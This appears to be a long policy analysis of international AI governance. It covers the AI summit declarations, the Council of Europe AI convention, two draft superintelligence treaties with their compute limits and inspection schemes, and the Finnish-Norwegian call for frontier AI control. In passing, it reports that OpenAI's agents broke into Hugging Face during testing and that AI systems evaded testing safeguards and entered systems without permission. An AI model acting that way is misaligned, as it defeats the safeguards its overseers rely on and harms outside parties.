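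Voluntary wording alone is not enough to get governments to sign. The Paris declaration was voluntary too, and about two weeks before the Delhi declaration, the United States and China both declined to sign a non-binding text on military AI at a summit in Spain. The military text's 20 points covered human oversight of AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command and risk assessments, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026). A government that signed it could expect critics to hold its armed forces to those points, whereas the Delhi text contains hardly anything that critics could accuse a government of breaking.

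India gave the United States other things it wanted that week. The two countries signed a declaration promising an approach to AI "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", and India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure the supply of chips and counter China. The United States may have signed the summit text partly out of courtesy to India, the host, which was cooperating on these other agreements.

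### Breadth against content

| | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul 2024 (ministers) | Paris 2025 | Delhi 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | 27 countries and the EU | About 60 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency |
| Notable absentees | Russia | China, Russia | United States, Britain, Russia | Nigeria, Pakistan, South Africa, Türkiye |
| Gravest danger mentioned | "Catastrophic" harm | "Severe" risks, such as AI that evades oversight | No catastrophic risk | "Potential security aspects" |
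| Main undertaking | Study the risks and meet again | Develop proposals for risk thresholds | Make AI inclusive and sustainable | Take note of voluntary projects |
| Legal duties | None | None | None | None |

The number of signatories roughly tripled between Bletchley and Delhi, while the language on catastrophe disappeared. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that Delhi's breadth was "by design", because the text created no firm expectations about testing, disclosure or liability. A Carnegie India essay collection (2026) describes the same change, from existential risk at Bletchley to "secure and trusted AI" in New Delhi.

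But a weaker text did not always win more support from the countries that matter most for frontier AI. Both the United States and China signed at Bletchley, which had the strongest language on catastrophe, while the United States did not sign the much milder Paris text. Politics outside the summits had also changed, because the American government that signed at Bletchley believed in AI safety policy and its successor did not. Many countries were also more worried about being left without AI than about AI escaping control, and India invited far more of them than Britain had. Even the mild Delhi text did not attract everybody, and the two Bletchley countries missing from its list were Nigeria and Türkiye.

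### What the Council of Europe gave up

The Council of Europe took longer and produced a treaty, the Framework Convention on AI and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. Its 46 member states, the EU and 11 other states, including the United States and the Vatican, negotiated the text for two years, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. China did not take part. Foreign ministers adopted the text in May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

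The first signatories were Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Norway, Moldova, San Marino, Britain, Israel, the United States and the EU (Eunews, 2024). The drafters had accommodated the United States in the text, and getting its signature on the first day was a considerable success for a European human rights treaty.

The main concession concerned private companies. The United States reportedly wanted the treaty to cover only the use of AI by public bodies, while the EU wanted companies included. Under the compromise, the treaty's principles apply to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each party must "address" the risks, either by applying the treaty's principles or by taking "other appropriate measures", and must declare which it will do.

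The declarations so far, collected in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, differ in how they treat companies. Norway will apply the convention's principles to them, and the EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" without specifying them. Two parties to the convention could therefore place quite different requirements on the same developer.

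The convention does not cover national defence. A party also does not have to apply it to activities that protect its national security, although these must still respect international law.

A third exemption, which matters even more for advanced AI, covers research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This makes sense for a treaty concerned with harms such as a welfare office refusing benefits on the advice of a faulty program. OpenAI's agents, however, were still in internal testing when they broke into Hugging Face. The convention could apply to an accident like that because the testing harmed outsiders, but it would not limit how powerful a model the company could train.

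### One ratification in two years

The convention needs only five ratifications to enter into force. According to the Council of Europe, at least three must come from its member states, and the treaty then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If the last of the five arrived in January 2027, the treaty would take effect on 1 May.

The Council of Europe convention had 21 signatories and one ratification on 23 October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Canada and Japan signed on the day of the Paris declaration, and Switzerland, Ukraine and Uruguay signed later in 2025. Albania was the latest to sign, in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026. The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of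 Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five needed but not towards the three that must come from member states. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately, although they make up more than half of the Council's membership. The three will therefore probably have to come from the 15 other member states that have signed. These include Britain and Switzerland as well as very small states such as Andorra and San Marino, and any three would be enough.

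This is a low threshold. The Mine Ban Treaty needed forty ratifications and still took effect 15 months after it opened for signature. Its members were giving up a weapon, while most signatories of the AI convention would have to make only modest changes to their laws. Lack of interest is therefore a more likely reason for the delay than fear of the obligations. The EU could ratify easily because its AI Act already did most of what the convention requires.

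Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe signing as a quick and easy signal, often to a foreign audience. Ratifying takes longer because groups at home have to accept the agreement as legitimate. By their corrected figures, 25 of the 143 signatories to the Arms Trade Treaty (about 17 per cent) have yet to ratify it. For the treaty banning nuclear weapons the figure is 21 of 95 (22 per cent), and for the AI convention it is 20 of 21 (95 per cent). The comparison is harsh because the AI convention has been open for only two years, but the other two treaties each needed 50 ratifications and still entered into force within about four years.

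They also point out that the longer a treaty takes, the more likely a new government is to take office and reverse its predecessor's position. This happened to the AI convention almost at once. The drafters exempted a great deal to get an American signature, and the Biden administration signed two months before the election that returned Trump to office. The Trump administration has not ratified it.

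If an AI treaty's drafters make a concession to a reluctant state, they would do better to get more than a signature in return. For example, they could offer an exemption only to states that ratify by a certain date. The Council of Europe convention instead gives every party the same freedom to decide how to address private companies, whenever it joins.

### Whether weak first texts lead to stronger ones

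Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, is among those who think weak texts are worth having. He said the most important thing about the Delhi summit was "that there are any commitments at all", and urged countries to build binding commitments on them (AFP, via Khaleej Times). The best precedent for this view is the Montreal Protocol on ozone, which came two and a half years after a framework convention that set no limits.

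The first AI summits also had results that outlasted the wording of their declarations. Britain and the United States set up institutes to test advanced models. According to Brookings, the American institute survived the change of government under a new name and still convenes an international network of such bodies. Governments at Bletchley also backed the scientific review that became the International AI Safety Report, and Bengio presented its latest edition in Delhi. If leaders ever negotiate limits on training, they will already have some of the testers they need and a shared body of evidence.

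Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, takes the opposite view. She called Delhi "another round of generic voluntary promises" and said its wide support showed that the industry approved of the agenda. A leader who has signed such a text can tell voters that the government has dealt with AI, and reporters may reinforce that claim, as EFE did when it described Delhi as the largest diplomatic agreement on AI in history. Companies can use promises similarly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues cite an assessment which found that AI companies' compliance with their voluntary commitments to the White House averaged 53 per cent.

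The summit texts did not get stronger over time, which supports the sceptics on that point. The Seoul ministers built on the Bletchley declaration within seven months, but the Paris text left out their thresholds and the Delhi text did not restore them. One possible reason is that each AI summit depends on its host, whereas the ozone convention kept its members meeting about the same problem. Those members therefore had somewhere to negotiate when the hole over Antarctica appeared. An AI summit's host can choose a new theme, as Britain did with safety, France with action and India with impact, and can ignore what the last summit promised.

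The stronger claim, that signing weak texts makes governments less willing to write better ones, has less support. Seven months after Delhi, more than 20 leaders were asking for binding measures, so signing a mild declaration had evidently not satisfied them. But the Hugging Face attack had happened in between, which may mean that an accident can restore political will that a summit has reduced. It is also unclear whether the texts would have been stronger without Bletchley, since the Trump administration would have opposed regulation anyway.

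For an advocate, this makes a declaration's follow-up commitments more important than its wording. A minister who won't accept limits on training might still accept a fixed subject for the next meeting, a standing secretariat, and a date by which officials must present draft rules. Governments can evade these commitments too, as the talks on autonomous weapons showed, but they would at least have to explain a missed deadline.

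The next summit is in Geneva in 2027. Switzerland, the host, could put the thresholds from the Seoul summit back on the agenda. It also signed the Council of Europe convention in March 2025, and could become one of the three member states that must ratify the convention for it to enter into force.

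## Two draft treaties on superintelligence

Hosts of the AI summits collected signatures but let the content of the statements shrink. In late 2025, two groups of campaigners instead first wrote down the limits they thought would prevent superintelligence, then worked out how to get states to accept them.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted an agreement for the United States and China to lead. A second draft, which Leicht attributes to ControlAI and the AI safety company Conjecture in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, starts with middle powers and assumes no help from either superpower at first. Neither is an official text. The two could be combined despite their different starting points, because the middle-power group could take its limits and inspections from the MIRI draft and add its own way of pressing other states to accept them.

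### The compute cap of 2023

An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), proposed a ban on AI systems that took more than 10²⁴ operations to develop, with safety rules for any above 10²¹. States would have reported their own stocks of advanced chips and met in Geneva at least once a year to review the limits. They would have negotiated the creation of an enforcement agency later.

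Miotti's draft also banned the use of systems above the limit, which would have outlawed GPT-4, which was already in use in 2023. The MIRI draft lets people keep using existing models. It sets the same limit for new ones, but by late 2025 that limit allowed more capable models than it had in 2023. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, a training run of 10²⁴ operations in late 2025 could achieve what took about nine times as many two years earlier.

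### What developers could still train

Under the MIRI draft, the size of a training run decides how inspectors treat it. (The H100 in the table is an Nvidia chip that many AI data centres use.)

| Size of run | Rule | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No report or approval | About a week on 16 H100s |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Inspectors approve and monitor it | DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took three times the upper limit |
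| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | GPT-4 took more than ten times this |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10²³ | Banned | Mainly affects models that already exist |

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than how much computing goes into it, but nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore set the computing limits low, and admit that the numbers are guesses. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. Developers have published the weights of many of them, so a treaty could not stop people from running them. The limit on further training (post-training) would at least forbid anyone to make them much more capable.

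A developer planning a training run between the two main limits would first show its code, its data and an estimate of the run's size to the treaty's technical body. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would then have to approve the run in writing. The run could use only methods from an approved list. A university in Brazil, for example, would need American and Chinese permission to train a mid-sized language model.

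A matching limit on hardware would require any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 compares a cluster of that size to that of a well-funded university laboratory. Sixteen H100s working at a realistic speed do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they reach 10²² in a little over a week and 10²⁴ in two years. An undeclared cluster of that size could therefore do small runs but would take two years to finish a forbidden one.

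### A council of two

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. At first it would consist only of the United States and China, which would have to decide unanimously and could each veto the technical body's decisions. The head of the technical body could change the limits in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. The two powers could also amend the whole treaty by mutual agreement, while other members could only recommend amendments.

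Scher and colleagues defend this by saying it reflects who leads in AI and keeps the rules flexible. But other countries would be accepting rules that two foreign governments could rewrite, which is a lot to ask. Mottley complained in Barbados that small countries often have no say in rules that affect them.

Unanimity also weakens inspections where they matter most. Any member could request a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, and the country concerned would have to open it within 24 hours. But the Council would have to approve the request unanimously, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory.

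Baruch would have opposed this veto. But, as Acheson and Lippmann argued in Baruch's day, a veto by one power would not stop the other from responding as it liked. Each power would also use its own intelligence agencies to verify compliance, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both. In practice, Washington and Beijing would each trust their own agencies more than the inspectors.

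### Finding the chips

Members would have 120 days after the treaty took effect to locate and register every cluster above the limit. Large data centres could stay where they are, with inspectors on site. Owners of small clusters would have to move their chips into monitored facilities, but would still own the chips and could use them remotely.

Scher and colleagues write that a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find and that intelligence agencies can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, and they expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The limit of 16 chips is therefore far too low to enforce by satellite, and governments would have to rely on sales records, interviews with technicians, and whistleblowers, whom members would promise asylum.

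A hidden cluster of 100 H100s could finish a forbidden training run of 10²⁴ operations in about four months, but a run a thousand times larger would take it more than 300 years. Inspectors could therefore miss small-scale cheating, but with today's methods such cheating would not produce a superintelligence.

Inspectors would also have to check what the declared chips are doing. They could use cameras and power meters, or rerun a declared job to see whether it matches the owner's description. One simple method is to require slow cables between chips. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so slow cables would prevent large-scale training but still let the chips run models for customers. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that tamper-resistant monitoring on the chips was two to five years away. Until it exists, people would have to be on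 site, and owners would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not verify.

The draft pays much less attention to what finished models do. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not seem capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer, but warned that this would eventually change. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test rather than a training run. The break-in was not a step towards superintelligence, but it suggests that a treaty signed now would need some control over how people use the strongest existing models. Scher and colleagues expect such control to be more invasive than checks on training.

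### Stages without dates

MIRI does not expect governments to sign all this at once. It describes one path, which it presents as a possibility and not as a recommendation:

1. The American and Chinese leaders jointly promise not to use AI for certain purposes, such as a first cyberattack on the other's power grid or hospitals. Both governments start tracking chips.
2. Officials set up a secure line, disclose their most consequential systems to each other once a year, and give warning of major training runs.
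3. The two governments negotiate limits on training and test the inspections on each other.
4. They conclude the treaty, and other countries join.

Two later stages cover research on safety and, eventually, building superintelligence once people know how to do it safely.

The plan is attractive mainly because its first stage requires very little of a leader. But that stage has no dates, and no conditions that would oblige the two governments to move to the next one. They could go no further than the secure line for years, just as members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have not moved beyond talks. Delay also makes the limits harder to check, so a slow start could cause the whole plan to fail.

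### Whether partial membership is enough

MIRI argues that an agreement can work without every country, provided that those outside it lack the necessary chips. This is its reply to the common objection that a treaty with gaps is useless because a single country could still build superintelligence.

The argument is that members would refuse to sell chips or chip-making machines to non-members, whose existing chips would wear out and become outdated. A non-member could rent computing power in a member country, but inspectors would be monitoring those machines. Members would forbid their citizens to help with banned research anywhere, so an engineer who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest. Members would also pay former AI developers to do safer work, which would make them more expensive for a rogue state to hire. Intelligence agencies would monitor any remaining activity.

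To encourage non-members to join, MIRI suggests giving countries that join access to members' computing clusters for socially useful work and helping poorer countries pay for monitoring. Members could also ban imports of AI services from non-members, partly because firms there could otherwise undercut competitors by spending less on safety.

MIRI itself lists many problems that non-members could cause. Companies could move forbidden research to an unmonitored country, and even a few experienced researchers who moved there could greatly strengthen its programme. Monitoring non-members is most expensive at the beginning, when there are many of them and few members to share the cost.

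The reply depends on which countries have already joined. MIRI expects the founders to include the United States, China, and suppliers such as Taiwan and the Netherlands. If those countries join, it is very plausible that nobody else could build up a stock of advanced chips. "Partial membership" then means a treaty that lacks some of the countries that matter least but still includes the United States and China, which makes its own AI chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that even a deal between the United States and China would gain only a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere, because the next closest developer would catch up.

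Whether states would accept and enforce such terms also depends on what their leaders already believe. When a reader asked why a state would agree to them, one of the drafters answered that the team imagines a world in which at least some leaders are already very worried about superintelligence. Such leaders would pay for the monitoring and enforce the chip ban even when they lost trade by doing so. Leaders without that worry might behave like the exporters who exempted India from the nuclear rules in 2008.

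### Starting without either superpower

The middle-power design is for leaders who are worried now and cannot wait for the United States and China to act. It rests on the argument in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* that once AI systems do most AI research, the country with the best AI will also improve it fastest, so its lead can only grow and a middle power cannot catch up. A middle power can side with a superpower and hope that the winner respects its sovereignty, which the design's authors call the "Vassal's Wager". But siding with the winner will not protect it if the winner loses control of its own AI.

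The treaty would have middle powers band together to deter anyone from building superintelligence. It would take effect once its signatories had at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population. Until then, they would not have to confront anyone and could see how many others were willing to join.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on what a middle power is, but a rule based on output and population does not need a definition. The European Union and India together would probably meet both conditions. Without India or China, reaching 1.6 billion people would take many developing countries.

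The rule's weakness is that it ignores chips, whereas the Montreal Protocol's clause counted the chemicals the treaty controlled. A coalition of the EU and India would include the Netherlands but not Taiwan, South Korea or Japan, which also matter to the chip supply. If they joined too, the coalition's first penalties would hurt much more.

The penalties begin with controls on exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and importing AI services from them. If a non-member's research crossed agreed red lines, members would jointly impose targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, then complete economic isolation. Acting together makes the response predictable and spreads any retaliation across all members.

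### How the pressure could grow

Barrett's work on the ozone treaty suggests that trade penalties are hardest to use when the coalition is small. As a rough illustration, suppose the United States produces 26 per cent of world output and China 17 per cent, close to the real figures, and that countries trade in proportion to the size of their economies. Suppose the coalition then cuts off all trade with every country outside it.

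| Coalition's share of world output | Foreign trade the US loses | Foreign trade a small member loses |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (the starting point) | 27% | 80% |
| 40% | 54% | 60% |
| 57% (everyone except the US and China) | 77% | 43% |
| 74% (China joins too) | 100% | 26% |

At the start, a full embargo would cost a typical member three times as large a share of its trade as it would cost the United States. Once members account for about 43 per cent of world output, each new member lowers the embargo's cost to members and raises it for outsiders.

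The last two rows show the incentives that the designers hope would bring in a superpower. If almost every other country had joined, China could escape isolation by joining too, which would leave the United States with nobody to trade with. The United States could do the same to China. Each would have a reason to join before the other, especially if it thought it was losing the AI race, since it would then be giving up less.

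Losing three quarters of its trade would hurt the United States less than the figure suggests, because it trades less, relative to the size of its economy, than most countries do. And if its leaders thought superintelligence was close, they might put up with almost any temporary loss for the chance of a permanent advantage. The designers accept this, and say that economic pressure alone may be enough only if the coalition forms early.

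### What Washington could do in return

A reader of the proposal pointed out that the United States could pressure the coalition's members one at a time, offering one a trade deal and threatening another with the loss of military protection, until leaving seemed sensible. One of the drafters agreed that this was a good point and said they had not had time to address it in the first version. The drafter suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect, but wrote that the coalition would ultimately hold only if its leaders were deeply convinced of the danger, including the risk that a superintelligence under American control would leave their own states with no real independence.

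Heavy penalties for defecting might keep members in, but they would deter governments that had not yet joined. Five countries left the Mine Ban Treaty when they felt threatened by Russia, even though they had given up only mines. Several likely members of an AI coalition depend on American troops or weapons for their defence.

Leicht thinks the approach is hopeless. He sees "no way" that the US government would let another country dictate its AI policy, because the subject is too polarised and defying foreigners wins votes at home too easily. He credits the Conjecture and ControlAI paper with honesty about what the approach would require, which he says includes threatening to sabotage a former ally's digital infrastructure. He complains that most other advocates of middle-power action have never explained in public how it would work.

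Forethought, a research group, gives middle powers nearly the opposite advice. It says they should secure access to American AI and build up things that powerful AI will need, such as factories, robots and chips. Those with nuclear weapons should keep them as leverage. Later, middle powers should try to make sure that any superintelligence would refuse to crush them. A finance minister would be much easier to persuade of this plan, but it works only if somebody knows how to make a superintelligence refuse things.

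### Force

Both drafts allow force as the final means of enforcement. Under the MIRI draft, members could take "protective actions" against any state, member or not, if there were credible evidence that it was building superintelligence in breach of the agreement's limits. These actions could include cyberattacks on its AI projects, seizure of its chips, and military strikes on its data centres. Except in emergencies, force would be a last resort, after measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, limit harm to civilians, and take no territory. Members would promise not to treat such an attack as aggression.

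The middle-power design similarly treats the most dangerous research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, which would let members claim a right of self-defence. Both claims stretch the law, because Article 51 of the UN Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack on any ordinary reading.

States do attack programmes they fear. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet computer worm, which wrecked Iranian centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. But neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, whereas the countries most likely to build a superintelligence do have them. A strike on a data centre in Nevada or Guizhou could start the war that the treaty was supposed to make less likely. Non-members would also be free to treat an attack as an act of war, because they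 would not have promised anything.

The promise may be almost as hard to get from members. An American president would have to ask the Senate to agree in advance that China could, in some circumstances, bomb an American data centre without reprisal. A member could strike first and leave the Council to review it afterwards. Because the Council's decisions must be unanimous, either superpower could block a finding against itself.

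The drafters reply that the danger of such attacks exists with or without a treaty. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reports that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also expect great powers to use cyberattacks, and perhaps strikes on data centres and power supplies, to stop a rival from racing to superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* argues that Chinese planners who believed the United States was about to succeed would have to choose between permanent subordination and military action.

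If states are going to strike anyway, a text that first sets conditions and offers inspections is an improvement. That reply is persuasive for leaders who already see superintelligence as a mortal threat. For a leader who does not, the clause mostly gives other countries a pretext to strike. Miotti, whose organisation backed the middle-power design, asked for much less in Persuasion. He wanted the United States to ban superintelligence at home, build an agreement with other countries, and deter outsiders through export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation. A first treaty could include those measures and, like most arms control treaties, not mention military action.

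### When training gets cheaper

A fixed limit on computing power becomes less effective each year as methods improve. Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would take, but suppose it is 10²⁷ operations with today's methods. If the requirement falls by a factor of three a year, then after a little over six years the same system would need only 10²⁴ operations, and a developer could build it without breaking the ban. About four years after that, 16 undeclared H100s could do the computation in nine days.

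This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as training, and let the technical body lower the limits at short notice. A ban on research might slow the decline considerably, but progress is uneven. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven on its own, equal to nearly two years of normal progress. Another advance of that size could come from a few people with ordinary computers, possibly in a country that never joined.

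MIRI thinks a rogue state short of chips would need many years of research to overcome the members' advantage. That seems plausible for one small state working alone, but it is unlikely to hold for the several decades that the drafters say the halt might have to last. They also concede that the technical situation could deteriorate if governments wait to act.

### Leaving the agreement

Under the MIRI draft, a state could leave with twelve months' notice, on the same grounds as under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Unlike under that treaty, it would have to use those months to hand over or permanently disable all its large chip clusters and chip-making machines while other members watched. After leaving, it could still be the target of protective actions.

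A state that wanted to leave in order to build superintelligence would be unlikely to dismantle its data centres first. The draft lets members keep their chips because they are useful, so a large power that withdrew could restart AI development quickly. If the chips and chip factories were destroyed instead, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the benefits in the meantime. Scher and colleagues mention other safeguards that they left out of the draft, including switches that would let the United States and China each permanently shut down the other's clusters, and moving important hardware to third countries.

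Every such measure makes the treaty harder to leave and less attractive to sign. A president who signed the draft as written would accept that the United States could never lawfully leave the treaty and still keep its AI industry. One drafter has said that the team has no particular expertise in withdrawal terms and little confidence in the ones it wrote. These terms would probably be among the first that either superpower tried to change.

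### Why a superpower would sign

The simplest criticism of both designs is that no superpower would agree to them. Scher and colleagues grant that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to do so. Opponents add that one side's restraint only helps the other. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute cited Alibaba as an example, a Chinese technology company whose chief executive has announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment.

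*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* uses game theory to argue that self-interest could still lead countries to a moratorium, and *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls a race to superintelligence self-defeating. In the race-or-hold example, self-interest also favoured holding, but only for leaders who put the risk of catastrophe above a few per cent and had some confidence that the rival would stop too. Inspections can give leaders that confidence, but they can't persuade them that the risk is that high.

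The reader who questioned the MIRI draft asked how a president who believed in the risk would persuade the politicians and business leaders behind him to accept the treaty. If China proposed it, they could say that China wanted to slow America down. The drafter answered that states could join and have access to chips, or stay out, get no chips and risk disruption. That is a good answer for Indonesia or Brazil, but not for the United States and China, because nobody would be left to deny them chips if they refused. The middle-power design is meant to supply the missing pressure, but it is weakest against the same two countries, at least until most of the world has joined.

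Advocates can point to a Future of Life Institute poll in which 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. A Reuters/Ipsos poll gave similar results. MIRI adds that political will often seems absent until it suddenly appears, perhaps after an alarming near miss. The Hugging Face break-in came two months after MIRI wrote this. Four months later, more leaders were asking for binding rules, but no government had opened formal negotiations on anything like either draft.

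## The Finnish-Norwegian call and the UN proposals

The campaigners who drafted the two superintelligence treaties had detailed rules but no government to propose them. In September 2026, Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, published a statement of about 250 words that set hardly any rules. Twenty countries signed it on the first day.

### What the leaders asked for

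The official text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), came out on 21 September, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. The signatories gave their reasons in this order:

1. AI could improve lives, advance science and strengthen economies.
2. The rapid development of frontier models poses serious risks to safety and security if nobody manages it properly.
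3. Capable AI systems have recently got round testing safeguards, exploited security flaws and entered real-world systems without permission.
4. Leading scientists and executives warn that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks.
5. Industry, governments and society must act now, without widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits.

They concluded that AI must stay under human "direction, oversight and control", and made three requests.

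| Addressed to | What the leaders wanted | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access | Who would make the testing mandatory, and what would happen to a model that failed |
| Governments and regional organisations | Common standards, shared reports of serious incidents, and scientific expertise and trusted evaluation for every region | Which standards, and which incidents count as serious |
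| UN member states | Build on existing bodies and explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds | The thresholds, and what states would do once they had met |

A leader could sign this without believing that AI might kill everyone, because the signatories mentioned neither extinction nor superintelligence. They relied on past events, mainly the summer's break-ins, and on warnings from people who build the technology. They also began with the reassurance that AI has benefits, which MIRI offers only after describing the danger.

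The only basis for reading the call as a demand for binding measures is the word "mandatory" in its request about testing. But the leaders addressed that request to companies, which cannot bind their competitors. Testing before release would also have done little to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, since OpenAI's agents escaped while the company was testing them. A rule to prevent that kind of accident would have to cover what developers do inside their laboratories.

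The third request comes closest to a treaty, although it only asks governments to "explore" an institution. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes that the statement creates no agency, sets no thresholds and requires no worldwide testing, so governments would still have to negotiate all three.

### Who signed

The official list has 22 names from 20 countries. President Stubb and Prime Minister Petteri Orpo both signed for Finland, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The Finnish press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), gives the same figures. News reports counted 20, 21 or 22 countries, and some mistook the 22 names for 22 countries. A day after the launch, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries plus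 the Commission. Either another country had joined by then or Finland was counted twice.

The 20 countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the Emirates, and presidents or prime ministers signed for the rest. France was not on the list, so reports that call it a founder are wrong.

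Shortly before the Barbados summit in November, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that 32 states and the Commission had signed, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Twelve of those countries had joined in the previous two months.

South Africa and Türkiye are the most surprising names because neither is listed among the countries that joined the milder New Delhi declaration in February. Canada, Ireland, Norway and South Africa worked together on the Mine Ban Treaty in the 1990s, so some of the founders have experience writing a treaty without the great powers.

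By a rough calculation from recent figures, the first 20 countries have about 15 per cent of the world's economic output and 6 per cent of its people. The middle-power treaty would need 20 per cent of each to take effect. Counting the whole European Union because von der Leyen signed would raise output to about 25 per cent but population only to about 9 per cent, and her signature does not commit the EU's members. Of the places most important to the supply of advanced chips, only the Netherlands signed at the launch. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan did not.

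### How Stubb and Støre gathered the group

Støre told the Norwegian newspaper VG that he had acted on concerns AI company representatives had expressed about their increasingly capable systems, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). ControlAI opens its briefings with the same kind of evidence, which seems to have prompted a head of government to act in this case. His account also gives some support to critics who say that the industry gets to define the risks.

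The first signatures probably came through existing friendships. Four of the five Nordic countries and two of the three Baltic states signed. The group also had members in Africa, the Gulf, Central Asia and Southeast Asia, which made it harder to dismiss as a European project.

Stubb and Støre made their call easy to join. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), which relays a Politico interview, reports that they chose not to ask for a pause or even a slowdown in AI development. Stubb said that he and Støre were not prophets of doom and listed three worries: biological weapons made with AI's help, cyberattacks by AI agents, and autonomous weapons that kill.

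Stubb was similarly flexible about the institution. He personally favoured a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency within the United Nations, but wanted to leave the form open so that nobody would reject the idea just because the UN would run it. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* interprets this as a reference to President Trump's dislike of the UN. Stubb argued that guardrails would serve both the United States and China, and hoped that both would eventually join. The launch came three days before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping.

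The Council of Europe also softened its convention for the Americans, who signed it but did not ratify it. Stubb and Støre made their concessions in advance and got neither. Those concessions do little harm in a statement with no legal force. They would matter more if treaty negotiators later started from the statement, because it contains no limit on training, the main protection in both draft treaties.

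Lawrence Wong, the prime minister of Singapore, gave his reasons in a Facebook post the next day. He wanted Singapore to benefit from AI but also to guard against its dangers, and "because these risks cross borders, effective safeguards will require international cooperation", according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. A small state with little influence over AI companies can't make itself safe by regulating at home, so it has more reason than most to want common rules. (The newspaper calls Singapore the only Asian signatory, but Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the Emirates are in Asia too.)

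AI agents had already targeted government websites in Australia and other countries when Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, signed the statement. He then went further than the statement and called for a pact like the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### The states that stayed out

Neither the United States nor China signed. Euronews' *Leaders push for AI safeguards as Trump touts 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) contrasts Trump's position with that of leaders who wanted safeguards.

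Britain, France, Italy and Poland were also missing at the launch, and neither InfoCom nor DCNews explains why. France may have preferred to lead its own initiative, since Macron launched the Paris Call seven weeks later. Britain's absence is more surprising, because it held the first AI summit and has one of the strongest government teams for testing models. But that team depends on American companies for early access to models, and Washington had been blocking that access until October, so Britain had something to lose by annoying the Trump administration.

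Støre wanted the G7 and the G20, under Britain's presidency in 2027, to take up the subject because he thinks they are smaller and more focused than the UN. Norway and Finland belong to neither group, so they would need others to act for them. The G7 looks unpromising, since only two of its seven members, Canada and Germany, signed at the launch, and the United States holds the presidency in 2027. The G20 is a better place to reach both the United States and China, but it works by consensus, so it is more useful for keeping leaders' attention on the subject than for writing rules that either country dislikes.

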